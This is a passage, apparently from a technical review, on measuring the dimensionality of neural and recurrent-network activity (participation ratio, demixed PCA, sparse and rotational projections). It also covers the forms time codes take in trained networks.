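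Consider one trajectory that lasts for a time $T$. The activity can't change direction instantly, and has to run for roughly an autocorrelation time $\tau$ before its pattern differs appreciably. The trajectory therefore has time for only about $T/\tau$ turns into new dimensions. Gao and colleagues worked out the constant and called the result the neuronal task complexity, or NTC:

$$\text{NTC} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}$$

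If a trial lasts 100 steps and the activity has an autocorrelation time of 25 steps, the NTC is about 3.2. The participation ratio can't exceed that value, whether the network has 128 units or 10,000.

If the task also varies something else, such as the direction of a reach, the same reasoning applies to that variable. The angles cover a range of $2\pi$, and the activity changes appreciably only over some angular distance $\Delta$. Multiplying the two limits gives

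$$\text{NTC} = \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{T}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}$$

In general, the NTC is a constant times the product of the ranges of the task variables, divided by the product of the distances over which activity stays similar. With $M$ recorded neurons, the theorem states that

$$\text{PR} \le \min(M, \text{NTC})$$

Gao and colleagues compared this limit with recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions.

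| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| Autocorrelation time (reaches lasted 600 ms) | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Autocorrelation angle | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The participation ratios are much closer to the NTC than to the number of neurons. Two further analyses support the idea that the task and the smoothness of the activity set the limit on dimension. Discarding up to two thirds of monkey H's neurons, or half of monkey G's, left the dimension along single trajectories about the same. Longer segments of the trajectories had more dimensions, roughly in proportion to $T/\tau$.

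They concluded that the activity was as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allowed. This seems a little generous for monkey G, whose participation ratio was only about half the limit, though the theorem doesn't require the ratio to be close to the limit. They also constructed a fast circuit that amplifies activity in a few directions and suppresses it in the rest, and its dimension stays far below the NTC however long the recording.

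*Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity* (Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera, 2016), however, reports that dimension in the sensory cortex of rats grew linearly with the number of neurons, and grew faster between trials than during stimuli. These results are consistent with the theorem, since activity between trials has no repeated task to average over, but they show that the limit for averaged activity can't be assumed to hold for single trials.

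Calling a trained network "low-dimensional" could mean that its activity had few dimensions in a particular experiment, which a low participation ratio is enough to support. It could also mean that the network's weights confine its activity to a few dimensions, but supporting that claim requires a participation ratio far below both the number of units and the NTC. *Structure and variability of delay activity in premotor cortex* similarly acknowledges that the simplicity of its reaching task may explain why it found only three main parameters in the activity before a reach.

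The stronger meaning is much easier to test in an artificial network than in a monkey. The experimenter can freeze the weights and run the network with longer trials, more conditions or faster inputs. If the participation ratio rises, the experiment was limiting it. Input speed matters because a network that simply follows a slow input has a long autocorrelation time $\tau$ and hence a low NTC. But $\tau$ also depends on the weights. A network that has learned a slow ramp has smooth activity because of its training, so a low NTC is not always caused by the design of the experiment.

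Voce and colleagues made a related comparison using two tasks with increasing memory spans. The network had to report whether the latest bit matched an earlier one in the first task, and whether the number of ones in a recent window was odd or even in the second. In their full model, which included a feedforward module, the number of components needed to capture 95% of the variance in the 64 recurrent units kept rising as the span grew. Because they continued training between spans, the rise may reflect new weights as well as the harder task.

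### Shares on held-out trials

Some of the variance that PCA finds in a recording is accidental. To measure how much of the structure repeats, the experimenter fits the components to some trials and computes their share on others. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be a test state minus the mean of the training states, and let the columns of $A_k$ be the first $k$ components from the training trials. The held-out share is

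$$1 - \frac{\sum_i |\mathbf{d}_i - A_kA_k^\top\mathbf{d}_i|^2}{\sum_i |\mathbf{d}_i|^2}$$

which is the fraction of the test variation that the projection keeps.

In the earlier example of 128 units with independent noise, the first component fitted to 50 samples captures about 5% of the variance in those samples. On new samples it captures about 0.8%, or 1/128, the same as any other direction.

Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High dimensional random walks can appear low dimensional*, measured held-out variance in simulated random walks, which put most of their variance on one component even when every direction is equally likely. When they fitted components to the first half of a 100-dimensional walk and applied them to the second half, most of the bias towards the first component disappeared. Splitting the second half into 25-step pieces and averaging the results reduced the bias further. In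 a second walk, they gave 14 of the 100 dimensions 100 times as much variance as the rest, and the held-out shares of variance recovered this difference.

Neighbouring time steps in a recurrent network's trial are nearly identical, so splitting them at random between the training and test sets leaves little new in the test set. Holding out whole trials is better but may not be enough. If the network has no noise and the test trials repeat the training inputs, the test states are exact copies of the training states, and the components capture the same share of variance in both sets. Holding out whole conditions, such as some of the interval lengths, tests whether the same axes describe activity absent from the training set.

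### Large shares and what they carry

Even a high share of variance on held-out conditions shows only that the network's state varies widely along a component, not which variable that variation encodes. Dividing the variance between time and condition requires other projections, and even then a variable's share may not reflect its importance to the task.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training networks to compute several features of the same input equally well. Their simplest experiment used a four-layer perceptron, a feedforward network without memory. It received 32 binary inputs and had two outputs:

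- The easy feature was the value of one input.
- The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. The two features were statistically independent, and the trained networks reported both perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues examined the last layer before the outputs. They fitted a linear regression on one set of inputs to predict each unit's activity from the value of a feature, then computed the variance it explained on another set.

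In *Representation biases*, a follow-up on what this means for neuroscience, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. On the first two principal components, the states formed two clusters according to the easy feature, with almost no sign of the hard one. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. They had to keep at least four components to get above chance on the hard feature. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components.

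A feature that takes each of two values half the time contributes a variance of $d^2/4$, where $d$ is the distance between the average states for the two values. The tenfold gap in variance is therefore only about a threefold gap in distance, which larger output weights can make up for.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. The network normally learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. When Lampinen and colleagues trained it on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance. The rest of the gap arose because an odd-or-even sum can be computed in many ways, which can spread its variance over several intermediate patterns. To capture all of these patterns, the researchers repeated the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs. The gap remained large with this change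 alone, but it disappeared when the network was also trained on the hard feature first. In some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Part of this difference follows directly from how often the features occurred, because the test inputs came from the same distribution. If a feature shifts the mean activity by a distance $d$, it contributes $0.09d^2$ to the variance when present 10% of the time and $0.25d^2$ when present half the time.

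Besides perceptrons, they tested transformers on sequences of letters, brackets and words, and tested plain convolutional networks and residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, on images. The results were broadly similar, with some exceptions. In the transformers, features that came earlier in the output tended to explain more variance. On images of single objects, the plain convolutional networks were biased towards colour, the easiest feature, but the residual networks were biased towards shape, the hardest. Perceptrons trained with a common optimiser (Adam) and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units, ended with a slight bias towards the hard feature. It is therefore not safe to assume which way a new network will be biased.

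Networks can compute two variables equally well and give them very different shares of the variance. The main experiments showing this didn't include recurrent networks, which may find different features hard to compute. For example, a recurrent network can track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even by storing one bit and flipping it at each 1, so this feature might not be especially hard for it. But the basic result doesn't depend on which variable is harder. If elapsed time dominates the first component of a network that also counts clicks, the count may still be in a component with a small share of the variance, and the network's answers may depend on that component.

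## Projections other than principal components

PCA chooses directions only by their variance, so an experimenter looking for a particular kind of structure can use a projection with a different objective. But a method designed to find rotations or short bursts of activity will usually find some, whether or not they matter to how the network works. Several of these methods also discard the changes over time that all trials share, which a timing study may need to keep.

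### Splitting activity by time and condition

Demixed PCA is useful when the experimenter knows the conditions and wants components that do not mix them with time. It starts by splitting each unit's activity into parts. For step $t$ of trial $r$ in condition $c$,

$$h_{tcr} = m + a_t + b_c + d_{tc} + e_{tcr}$$

Here $m$ is the unit's overall mean. The time part $a_t$ is the average at step $t$ over all conditions and trials, minus $m$. The condition part $b_c$ is the average for condition $c$ over all steps and trials, minus $m$. The interaction $d_{tc}$ is the average for condition $c$ at step $t$, minus $m$, $a_t$ and $b_c$. Trial noise $e_{tcr}$ is the activity on a single trial at step $t$, minus the average for its condition at that step.

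Suppose a unit starts at −0.1 in both conditions and rises by 0.4 per step in condition A and by 0.2 per step in condition B. Its overall mean is 0.2.

| Step | Average, A | Average, B | Time part | Condition part, A / B | Interaction, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.1 / −0.1 | −0.1 / 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 / −0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 / −0.1 | 0.1 / −0.1 |

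At step 3 in condition A, for example, the terms add up to 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. If each condition has two trials, one 0.05 above the average at every step and one 0.05 below, the noise has a variance of 0.0025. The variance is 0.06 for time, 0.01 for condition and 0.0067 for the interaction. With equal numbers of trials per condition, the parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance. Time accounts for 76% of the total, condition for 13%, the interaction for 8% and noise for 3%.

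Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, merge the condition part with its interaction, because they expect every neural signal to change over time. They then look for axes that recover each part from the full activity. Let $X_\phi$ be a matrix of the same shape as the centred data $X_c$ that contains only part $\phi$. Demixed PCA minimises

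$$\|X_\phi - X_cD_\phi F_\phi\|^2 = \|X_\phi - X_\phi D_\phi F_\phi\|^2 + \|(X_c - X_\phi)D_\phi F_\phi\|^2$$

The decoder $D_\phi$ turns the activity into a few scores, and the encoder $F_\phi$ turns the scores back into activity. On the right-hand side, the first term is the variance of the part that the axes do not capture, and the second is the contribution from other parts and from noise. The solution is to predict $X_\phi$ from $X_c$ by linear regression and then apply PCA to the predictions.

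A network of two units shows why the decoder and encoder have to differ. Suppose the state moves along (1, 0) as time passes and along (0.8, 0.6) when the condition changes. The score on (1, 0) then changes with the condition as well as with time. A decoder of (1, −1.33) gives 1 for a unit movement along (1, 0) and 0 for a movement along (0.8, 0.6), so its score reflects time alone. The encoder is still (1, 0), the direction in which the activity moves over time. However, independent noise in the two units has 2.8 times as much variance on the decoder as on (1, 0). With noisy data, demixed PCA therefore leaves some effect of the condition in the time score to limit the noise.

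Kobak and colleagues applied the method to four sets of recordings from monkeys and rats, and its components captured almost as much variance as ordinary principal components. The method needed about 100 neurons for good separation. It also requires discrete conditions, with data from every combination of them, and it fails if two variables change the activity along the same directions. Trials must be of equal length, which makes the method harder to apply to timing tasks.

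The labels that demixed PCA gives to components can also be misleading. In one of the monkey tasks, a second square appeared either in the same place as the first or in the opposite place. Its location therefore depended on both the first location and the trial type, so demixed PCA assigned signals about it to their interaction. Kobak and colleagues recognised these components as ordinary stimulus signals, but someone who didn't know the task well could have mistaken them for a more elaborate computation. Components labelled "time" need similar care, because smooth noise can give them a wave-like shape.

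### The condition-independent component

The time part often accounts for most of the signal variance, which excludes the estimated noise. Condition-independent components held 65–90% of it in all four datasets. In one task, monkeys felt two vibrations three seconds apart and reported which had the higher frequency. The three largest components in that task were all condition-independent and included ramps during the delay. Kobak and colleagues think general rises in firing during certain periods of the task explain part of this, and suggest more tentatively that breathing, body movement or motivation may also contribute.

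Kaufman, Seely and colleagues reported a similar result for motor cortex in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing but Not Movement Type* (2016), where the largest component reflected when the animal moved but not which movement it made.

Recurrent networks have no breathing or motivation, but their trials often start from the same state and present the same cues in the same order. One would therefore expect a large condition-independent component in most of them, including those whose tasks don't require tracking elapsed time.

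The time part can also be large when the network has no clock separate from its conditions. In the worked example, the time part holds 78% of the variance of the condition averages, but the unit only ramps at a speed that depends on the condition. The time part rises by 0.3 per step, a speed that occurs in neither condition. Plotting the score separately for each condition helps distinguish a shared signal from this kind of ramp. In the vibration task, the curves for all 12 conditions lay close together on the condition-independent components, as expected for a shared signal. For the unit in the example, the two curves would spread apart.

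Researchers who only want to compare conditions have little use for the part of the activity that the conditions share. Goudar and Buonomano (2017), in *Encoding Sensory and Motor Patterns as Time-Invariant Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to recognise a spoken digit and then write it by moving a simulated pen. They wrote 98.7% of 410 new utterances correctly, compared with 20% for networks in which only the output weights had been trained. In plots of the principal components, the trajectories for "six" and "eight" formed narrower and more clearly separated bundles after training. A component that followed the same course for both digits would add nothing to this comparison, but it would be one of the first places for a timing researcher to look for a signal that tracks time since the start of the trial.

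### Regression axes

Demixed PCA cannot use a variable that takes a different value on every trial. Regression can. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues introduced a widely used version in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), under the name targeted dimensionality reduction. The experimenter regresses each unit's activity on the task variables, for example

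$$h_i = \beta_{i0} + \beta_{i1}\,\text{stimulus} + \beta_{i2}\,\text{decision} + \text{error}$$

The coefficients $\beta_{i1}$ for all units together form the stimulus axis, and the coefficients $\beta_{i2}$ form the decision axis.

These coefficients show how activity changes with a variable, so they are encoders as defined above. In the two-unit network, regression on time and condition would correctly return (1, 0) for time, but the score on that axis would still change with the condition. Kobak and colleagues found similar mixing in the vibration task, where the regression axes for stimulus and decision each carried some activity related to the other variable. Together the two axes accounted for less than a quarter of the variance, while the first six principal components accounted for 69%.

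The original method also gives one axis per variable and ignores the condition-independent part. A single axis poorly fits a representation that changes direction during the trial, as the memory of the first vibration did during the delay.

If an experimenter adds elapsed time to the list of variables, regression will return a time axis for any network whose activity drifts during the trial. If the clicks are evenly spaced, it also cannot distinguish a time axis from a count axis. The experimenter has to choose a variable first, and regression only finds where in activity space that variable would be.

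### Sparse components

Sparse component analysis needs no labels. It suits networks that may perform several operations at different times, such as storing a stimulus and later producing a response. Zimnik, An and colleagues, in *Recovering the building blocks of separable computations from neural population activity*, which *Neuron* published in 2026 under a different title, minimise

$$\|W(X - XUV)\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{sparse}}\|XU\|_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}}\|VV^\top - I\|^2$$

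The matrix $U$ turns activity into factors, the method's equivalent of scores, and $V$ reconstructs the activity from them. The weights in $W$ stop periods of strong activity from dominating the fit. The middle term is the sum of the absolute values of all the factors, so it favours factors that are zero most of the time. The last term keeps the factors' directions at right angles to each other.

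Suppose one operation puts the state at (1, 0) and another, at a different time, puts it at (0, 1). The absolute values add up to 1 at each time. Axes rotated by 45 degrees reconstruct the activity equally well, but both factors are then active at both times and the sum rises to about 1.41, so the sparsity term favours the original axes. In a tutorial simulation, Musacchio (*Sparse component analysis*) mixed two partly overlapping processes and then rotated the first two principal components to the sparsest angle. The components' average correlation with the true processes rose from 0.63 to 0.85.

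In monkeys' motor cortex, the method found separate factors for preparing a reach, making it and holding the final posture, although Zimnik and colleagues gave it no information about when these periods began. It also recovered factors that an artificial network reused across several tasks. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* used the method because the paper's earlier analyses had required an informed guess about which skills were relevant at which moments.

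Sparsity no longer separates two processes when they overlap for more than about 58% of their duration. The sparsest axes then show what the processes have in common and how they differ. This is a serious limitation for timing tasks, where a network may hold a stimulus in memory while a ramp tracks the delay. These two signals overlap almost completely, and the method can separate them only if the experiment includes conditions with one and not the other. A single time code whose activity passes through one direction after another may also come out as several factors, each active for part of the interval, even though they are not separate computations.

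### Nonlinear embeddings

A path that is straight and evenly paced in activity space stays so on any linear projection. Nonlinear embeddings lose this property but can show structure that a few linear axes would flatten.

Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, developed a projection method called MM-PHATE for following recurrent networks through training. Each point in their plots is one unit at one time step and one training epoch, whereas the plots discussed so far have one point per hidden state. MM-PHATE links each unit to others with similar activity at the same step and epoch, and to itself at other steps and epochs. It then treats the links as probabilities of moving from point to point in a random walk. The distance between two points depends on the logarithms of their probabilities of reaching every other point after several moves. Finally, the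 method arranges the points in two or three dimensions to match these distances as closely as possible.

Distances on the plot therefore don't measure differences in activity. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 differ by as much on a log scale as probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, so links that the random walk rarely follows can affect the layout as much as common ones. Neither a straight line nor even spacing on the plot shows that a unit's activity ramps at a constant rate.

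MM-PHATE is also a poor choice for finding a shared clock. Before building the links, Xie and colleagues subtract each unit's mean over all inputs at each step and divide by its standard deviation. The subtraction removes any ramp that is the same for every input, and the division enlarges the small differences that remain. The method is better suited to showing how groups of units form and change during training, which is what it was designed for. Any claim about speed or straightness should be based on the original hidden states.

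### Rotations and the random-plane baseline

When activity seems to cycle, researchers often use jPCA, which looks for a plane in which the state rotates. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, describe the usual procedure. It keeps the first six principal components, fits the velocity of the scores $\mathbf{z}$ with

$$\dot{\mathbf{z}} = M\mathbf{z}, \qquad M^\top = -M$$

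and selects the plane with the fastest rotation. The constraint on $M$ makes $\mathbf{z}^\top M\mathbf{z}$ zero, so the fitted velocity is always at right angles to the state. The model can turn, but it cannot grow, shrink or ramp. For a single plane, the best-fitting rate of rotation is

$$\omega = \frac{\sum(z_1\dot z_2 - z_2\dot z_1)}{\sum(z_1^2 + z_2^2)}$$

The skew-symmetric matrix $M$ that jPCA fits is almost never exactly zero in real data, so jPCA returns a rotation even when rotation describes the activity badly. Comparing the fit with that of an unconstrained $M$ shows how much the constraint worsens it.

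Researchers disagree about how informative the rotations are. One objection is that sequential activity alone can produce a loop. If one group of units becomes active before a second and also falls silent before it, the state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0). Inputs that arrive one after the other could produce this loop in units with no recurrent connections. Chen and colleagues accept that sequential activity can create such loops, but argue that rotation can still shape behaviour.

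They also show that jPCA's results can depend on averaging. In a monkey's reaching movements, jPCA found clear rotations in the averages for each condition but none when fitted to single trials. Before fitting, they subtracted the mean across conditions at each time step, so a clock common to all the reaches could not have appeared in the plane.

Their own method, rotational component analysis (RCA), searches all planes and does not start from the leading principal components. For each small step, it computes the circulation $J$, which is the numerator of $\omega$ for that step alone. It then chooses the plane that maximises

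$$\hat\sigma = \frac{2\bar{J}^2}{\tau\,\mathrm{Var}(J)}$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the mean circulation and $\tau$ is the length of a step. A weak rotation can win if it is consistent.

Chen and colleagues fitted this plane to recordings of 25 resting mice, then tested whether the state when a randomly timed tone sounded predicted whether the mouse would pull a lever. They rescaled both axes of the plane to unit variance and measured how steeply the probability of a response changed across it. The gradient was about three times as steep in the rotational plane as in the plane of the first two principal components, even though the rotational plane accounted for only 0.6% of the variance and the first two principal components accounted for 87%.

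They repeated the comparison in a 64-unit recurrent network that they trained to move its output as far as possible in the ten steps after a randomly timed cue. They fitted the planes to the network's activity without any input, then measured the gradient of response strength over 20,000 trials, using the state one step before the cue.

| Plane | Gradient, mice | Gradient, 64-unit network |
|---|---|---|
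| RCA | 0.151 | 0.268 |
| jPCA | 0.078 | 0.255 |
| PCA | 0.050 | 0.254 |
| Random planes drawn for comparison | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the network, the rotational plane gave a steeper gradient than all 1,000 random planes, but its gradient was only about 5% steeper than that of the PCA plane. A difference that small could easily change with another set of initial weights. Chen and colleagues think the gradients were so close because the task was simple and made the network's activity low-dimensional, so all three methods found much the same plane. This is plausible, and measuring the angles between the planes would test it.

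If they are right, PCA may be enough for many small networks trained on one task, and a purpose-built projection will help mainly when the relevant activity has little variance, as in the mice. PCA does not use the order of the states, yet its plane predicted the response almost as well, which also weakens the case that rotation itself was important in the network.

Random planes are a useful minimum standard, but they are easy to beat when activity is low-dimensional, because most planes drawn at random from 64 dimensions line up poorly with the few directions in which the state varies widely. Random planes drawn from within the leading principal components would be a harder test. Regressing response strength on all 64 units would also help, because it gives the steepest linear gradient that any plane could achieve and would show how much the three methods could still improve.

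## The forms that time codes take in recurrent networks

PCA may find a direction that tracks elapsed time (a time axis) in one network but not in another that keeps time equally well. Whether it finds one depends on how the activity changes during the interval. The activity can ramp, oscillate, pass from unit to unit in a sequence, or follow the same path at different speeds for different intervals.

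### Ramps, rings and sequences

The simplest time code is a ramp, in which the network adds the same amount to its state at every step:

$$\mathbf{h}_{t+1} = \mathbf{h}_t + a\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{h}_0 + at\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a unit vector and $a$ is the distance moved per step. Such a network is an integrator because it sums a constant input. Its state moves along a straight line, so the first component holds all the variance and its score changes by $a* at every step. If the network responds once its state has moved a fixed distance $\theta$, then responding after $T$ steps requires $a = \theta/T$.

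An integrator must keep all of its old value at each step. If it kept only 98% of its displacement each time, the last of 50 steps would be only 37% as long as the first. The path would still be a straight line and the first component would still explain all the variance, so we can't tell from the variance share whether the steps are equal in length.

In an oscillator, two coordinates of the state, written here as $\mathbf{z}$, turn by a fixed angle $\omega$ at every step:

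$$\mathbf{z}_{t+1} = r\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega & -\sin\omega\\ \sin\omega & \cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\mathbf{z}_t$$

If $r = 1$, the state goes round a ring and returns to its starting point after $2\pi/\omega$ steps, while if $r$ is below 1, it spirals inwards. On a ring with a period of ten steps, the state is the same at steps 3, 13 and 23, so no decoder can tell them apart. A second oscillator with a period of seven steps would extend the range, because the two together repeat only every 70 steps. Stine and Jazayeri (2025), in *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing*, compare this arrangement to the hands of a clock, though they find little direct evidence for it in the brain. A slow drift at right angles to the ring would also separate the cycles by stretching the ring into a helix.

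In a sequence, each unit passes its activity to the next:

$$h_{i+1,\,t+1} = h_{i,\,t}$$

The first unit starts at 1 and the others at 0, so every step has its own state until the last unit becomes inactive. *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics of pattern generator circuits* (Pehlevan, Ali and Ölveczky, 2018) found that songbirds can change the length of one segment of their song without changing the timing of the rest. They argue that feedforward sequences suit this adjustment better than randomly connected recurrent networks do, because each moment in a sequence has its own pattern of activity.

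The table compares these codes over 50 steps. The last column gives the share of the variance in elapsed time that the best linear decoder can explain.

| Activity | First component's share | Elapsed time explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 100% | 100% |
| Ring, one cycle | 50% | 61% |
| Ring, five cycles | 50% | 2.5% |
| Sequence of 50 units, one step each | 2% | 100% |

The ramp has a time axis, and PCA finds it. The sequence also has one, since a decoder with a weight of 1 on the first unit, 2 on the second and so on returns the exact step number. But PCA does not single out that direction because, as noted earlier, the components of such a sequence all explain equal variance. The ring has no useful time axis after several cycles.

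Units in trained networks usually stay active for more than one step, which makes a sequence look lower-dimensional. Suppose 50 units form a closed loop and each has a bell-shaped response centred on its own step. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 18 components if the responses have a standard deviation of one step, but only four if it is five steps. In the five-step case, the first two components trace a ring, as an oscillator's would. Stine and Jazayeri therefore warn against using the number of dimensions to tell coding schemes apart.

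### Different solutions to the same task

Networks trained on the same task can encode time in different forms. Jarne and colleagues trained ten networks from each of two kinds of random starting weights, and found that some networks ramped while others oscillated. In the simplest task, the network had to report the sign of a pulse after a fixed delay. In another, the size of the pulse indicated whether to wait 50 or 100 steps.

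The eigenvalues of the recurrent weights help explain why some networks ramped or decayed and others oscillated. Near a fixed point, a real eigenvalue multiplies the activity along one direction by the same number at every step, which produces slow growth or decay. A pair of complex eigenvalues produces the rotation in the oscillator equation. Trained networks that ramped or decayed had a dominant real eigenvalue, while those that oscillated had complex eigenvalues. Orthogonal starting weights made oscillations more likely, probably because most eigenvalues of a random orthogonal matrix are complex and have magnitude 1, so the network starts with rotations that fade slowly.

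The first three components captured over 85% of the variance across the tasks, so a high share of variance did not indicate which solution a network had found, but the plotted trajectories did. In the ramping networks, the level of activity marked elapsed time, while in the oscillating ones Jarne and colleagues describe time as the number of cycles completed.

A ring alone can't store the number of completed cycles, because the state would be the same after two cycles as after three. Something else must change from cycle to cycle, such as the size of the oscillation or the activity in another direction. That slower change could be the more useful time axis, even if it accounts for much less variance than the oscillation.

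Fixed response times more often led to oscillations, and delays that varied between trials more often led to ramps or decays. Surprisingly, networks consistently oscillated when they had to add up a noisy signal before responding, even though adding up a signal is what an integrator does.

A ring is enough to represent time in a repeating cycle. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs*, DelMastro, Arora and colleagues (2023) divided time into ten-step cycles, with five steps of day and five of night. At each step, the network received one of two symbols at random. The correct answer to symbol b was always 2, but the correct answer to a was 1 by day and 2 by night. No input indicated the time, so the network had to keep track of it.

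Projected onto the first three components, the states of a trained 32-unit network formed two rings. A state's ring indicated the most recent symbol, and its position on the ring indicated the time modulo 10. When the network received the same symbol at every step, its state still went around the ring in almost exactly ten steps, so the rhythm came from the network's own dynamics rather than from a pattern in the input.

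DelMastro and colleagues also tracked how the rings formed. Early in training, each symbol had one stable fixed point, and any oscillation around it died away. If $r$ is 0.95, for example, only 8% of the oscillation remains after 50 steps, so the network retains little information about the time of day. Training gradually raised $r$. Once $r$ passed 1, the oscillation could sustain itself, and the network's nonlinearity limited its size. Accuracy on symbol a stayed below 65% for at least half of training on average, then rose above 90% fairly quickly. Across 15 runs, $r$ averaged close to 1 when accuracy passed 75%. The rings and the skill therefore appeared together, which is good evidence for a link, though disrupting the rings in a trained network would test it more directly.

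### One path at different speeds

A network that has to produce several intervals can follow the same path each time and change only its speed. For an interval of $T$ steps,

$$\mathbf{h}^{(T)}_t = \mathbf{g}(t/T)$$

where $\mathbf{g}$ is a fixed path through activity space. On a plot of the components, the trajectories for all intervals overlap, and the state moves half as fast when the interval is twice as long. It is in the same place at step 25 of a 50-step interval as at step 50 of a 100-step interval. Any axis along the path therefore carries the fraction of the interval completed. To recover elapsed time in steps, a decoder also needs $T$.

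This kind of scaling requires a way to change speed without changing the weights. Stine and Jazayeri explain why a constant input generally cannot do this in a linear network, whose state $\mathbf{x}$ follows

$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{i}$$

The matrix $M$ describes the connections, $\mathbf{i}$ is the input and $\tau$ sets the timescale. If the network starts from zero, doubling the input doubles the state at every moment but does not make it evolve any faster. A perfect integrator is an exception, because $M$ is zero along its line and doubling the input doubles the slope. In a recurrent network, however, a stronger input is also likely to shift the baseline of the ramp or bend it, and the network would then cross a fixed threshold at the wrong time.

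Nonlinear units offer another way to control speed. The slope of the tanh function is 1 at an input of 0, 0.42 at an input of 1 and 0.07 at an input of 2. A constant input that pushes a unit towards the flat part of the curve therefore weakens its response to the rest of the network, much as weaker connections would. Stine and Jazayeri describe networks that learned to control their speed this way on a task that researchers had also given to monkeys. The monkeys had to wait either 800 or 1,500 milliseconds, depending on the colour of a cue. Activity in their medial frontal cortex stretched or compressed to fit the interval, while the thalamic neurons that project there mostly held a steady level of activity that depended on the cue.

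Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, studied when such control extends to new intervals. They used low-rank networks, whose recurrent weights have the form

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{R}\mathbf{m}_k\mathbf{n}_k^\top$$

with $R$ much smaller than the number of units $N$. Whatever the state $\mathbf{h}$, the recurrent input $W\mathbf{h}$ is a combination of the few vectors $\mathbf{m}_k$. Beiran and colleagues found that confining the dynamics in this way let a constant input control the timing even at levels absent from training. Different input levels shifted the trajectory and changed its speed while largely preserving its shape. The plot is then a stack of similar paths, in which one direction separates the intervals and the others show progress through them.

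### How the task and its phases shape the code

How the experimenter signals two intervals can affect whether a network uses the same path for both. Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano (2022), in *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, trained networks of 200 units to produce an output that peaked after either 3 or 6 seconds. In one version of the task, the level of a continuous input indicated the interval. In the other, one of two brief inputs indicated it at the start. They trained 20 networks on each version, with the same required outputs.

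The two intervals were compared by matching each moment of the short trial to the most similar state on the long trial. If the network scales one path in time, the closest match to the state 2 seconds into the short trial comes at 4 seconds on the long trial. If it keeps absolute time, the match comes at 2 seconds, and the short path overlaps the first half of the long one. If it uses a separate path for each stimulus, the matches follow neither pattern.

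| | Continuous input | Brief inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type of unit | Scaling | Stimulus-specific |
| Variance on the first three components | 88% | 70% |
| Response to an intermediate input | An intermediate interval | Usually close to 3 or 6 seconds |
| Timing under added noise | Less precise | More precise |

The difference in variance is expected because two similar paths can share the same few dimensions, while two separate paths need more. When the level-coded input was also made brief, the networks responded more categorically to intermediate values. This fits the speed-control account, in which the input must be present throughout the interval to set the speed.

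Zhou and colleagues also found that the output ramped in both versions, but few hidden units did. Most of the activity looked like a sequence. A weighted sum of units that are active in sequence can produce a ramp, as the decoder in the earlier example does, so a ramp in the output is weak evidence of an integrator in the hidden state.

A single network can also change its code during a trial. Bi and Zhou (2019), in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, trained networks of 256 units to measure the interval between two pulses, store it over a variable delay, and reproduce it after a Go cue. They analysed intervals from 600 to 1,200 milliseconds.

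- While the network measured the interval, its state followed the same path on every trial until the second pulse. Without noise this has to happen, because the inputs are identical up to that point. The position along the path when the pulse arrived gave the interval.
- During the delay the state slowed down. By the end, the states for different intervals lay nearly on a line, with 90% of their variance on one component, and the position along it was a linear function of the interval.
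- While the network reproduced the interval, part of the activity followed one path at a speed inversely proportional to the interval. Three dimensions in which scaling explained 98% of the variance held about 43% of the total.

A direction that tracked time in each phase would thus represent elapsed time in the first phase, a stored duration in the second, and the fraction of the interval completed in the third. Labelling one component of activity across the whole trial "time" would hide these differences.

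Bi and Zhou found the same three stages when networks had to judge which of two intervals was longer. During the second interval, the state reached a critical point when that interval had lasted as long as the first. After that, the network no longer needed to measure time, because the second interval was already certain to be longer. In another task, networks also had to remember a location, and the trajectories for different locations were roughly parallel. The directions for time and location were nearly perpendicular, which helps a time decoder fitted at one location work at others.

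The starting weights may have influenced these results. Each unit began with a connection of strength 1 to itself, which favours sustained activity, and random connections to the others, which favour sequences. Initialisation strongly affected the networks of Jarne and colleagues, so it would be useful to know whether the three stages still appear with different starting weights.

### Loops that follow the environment

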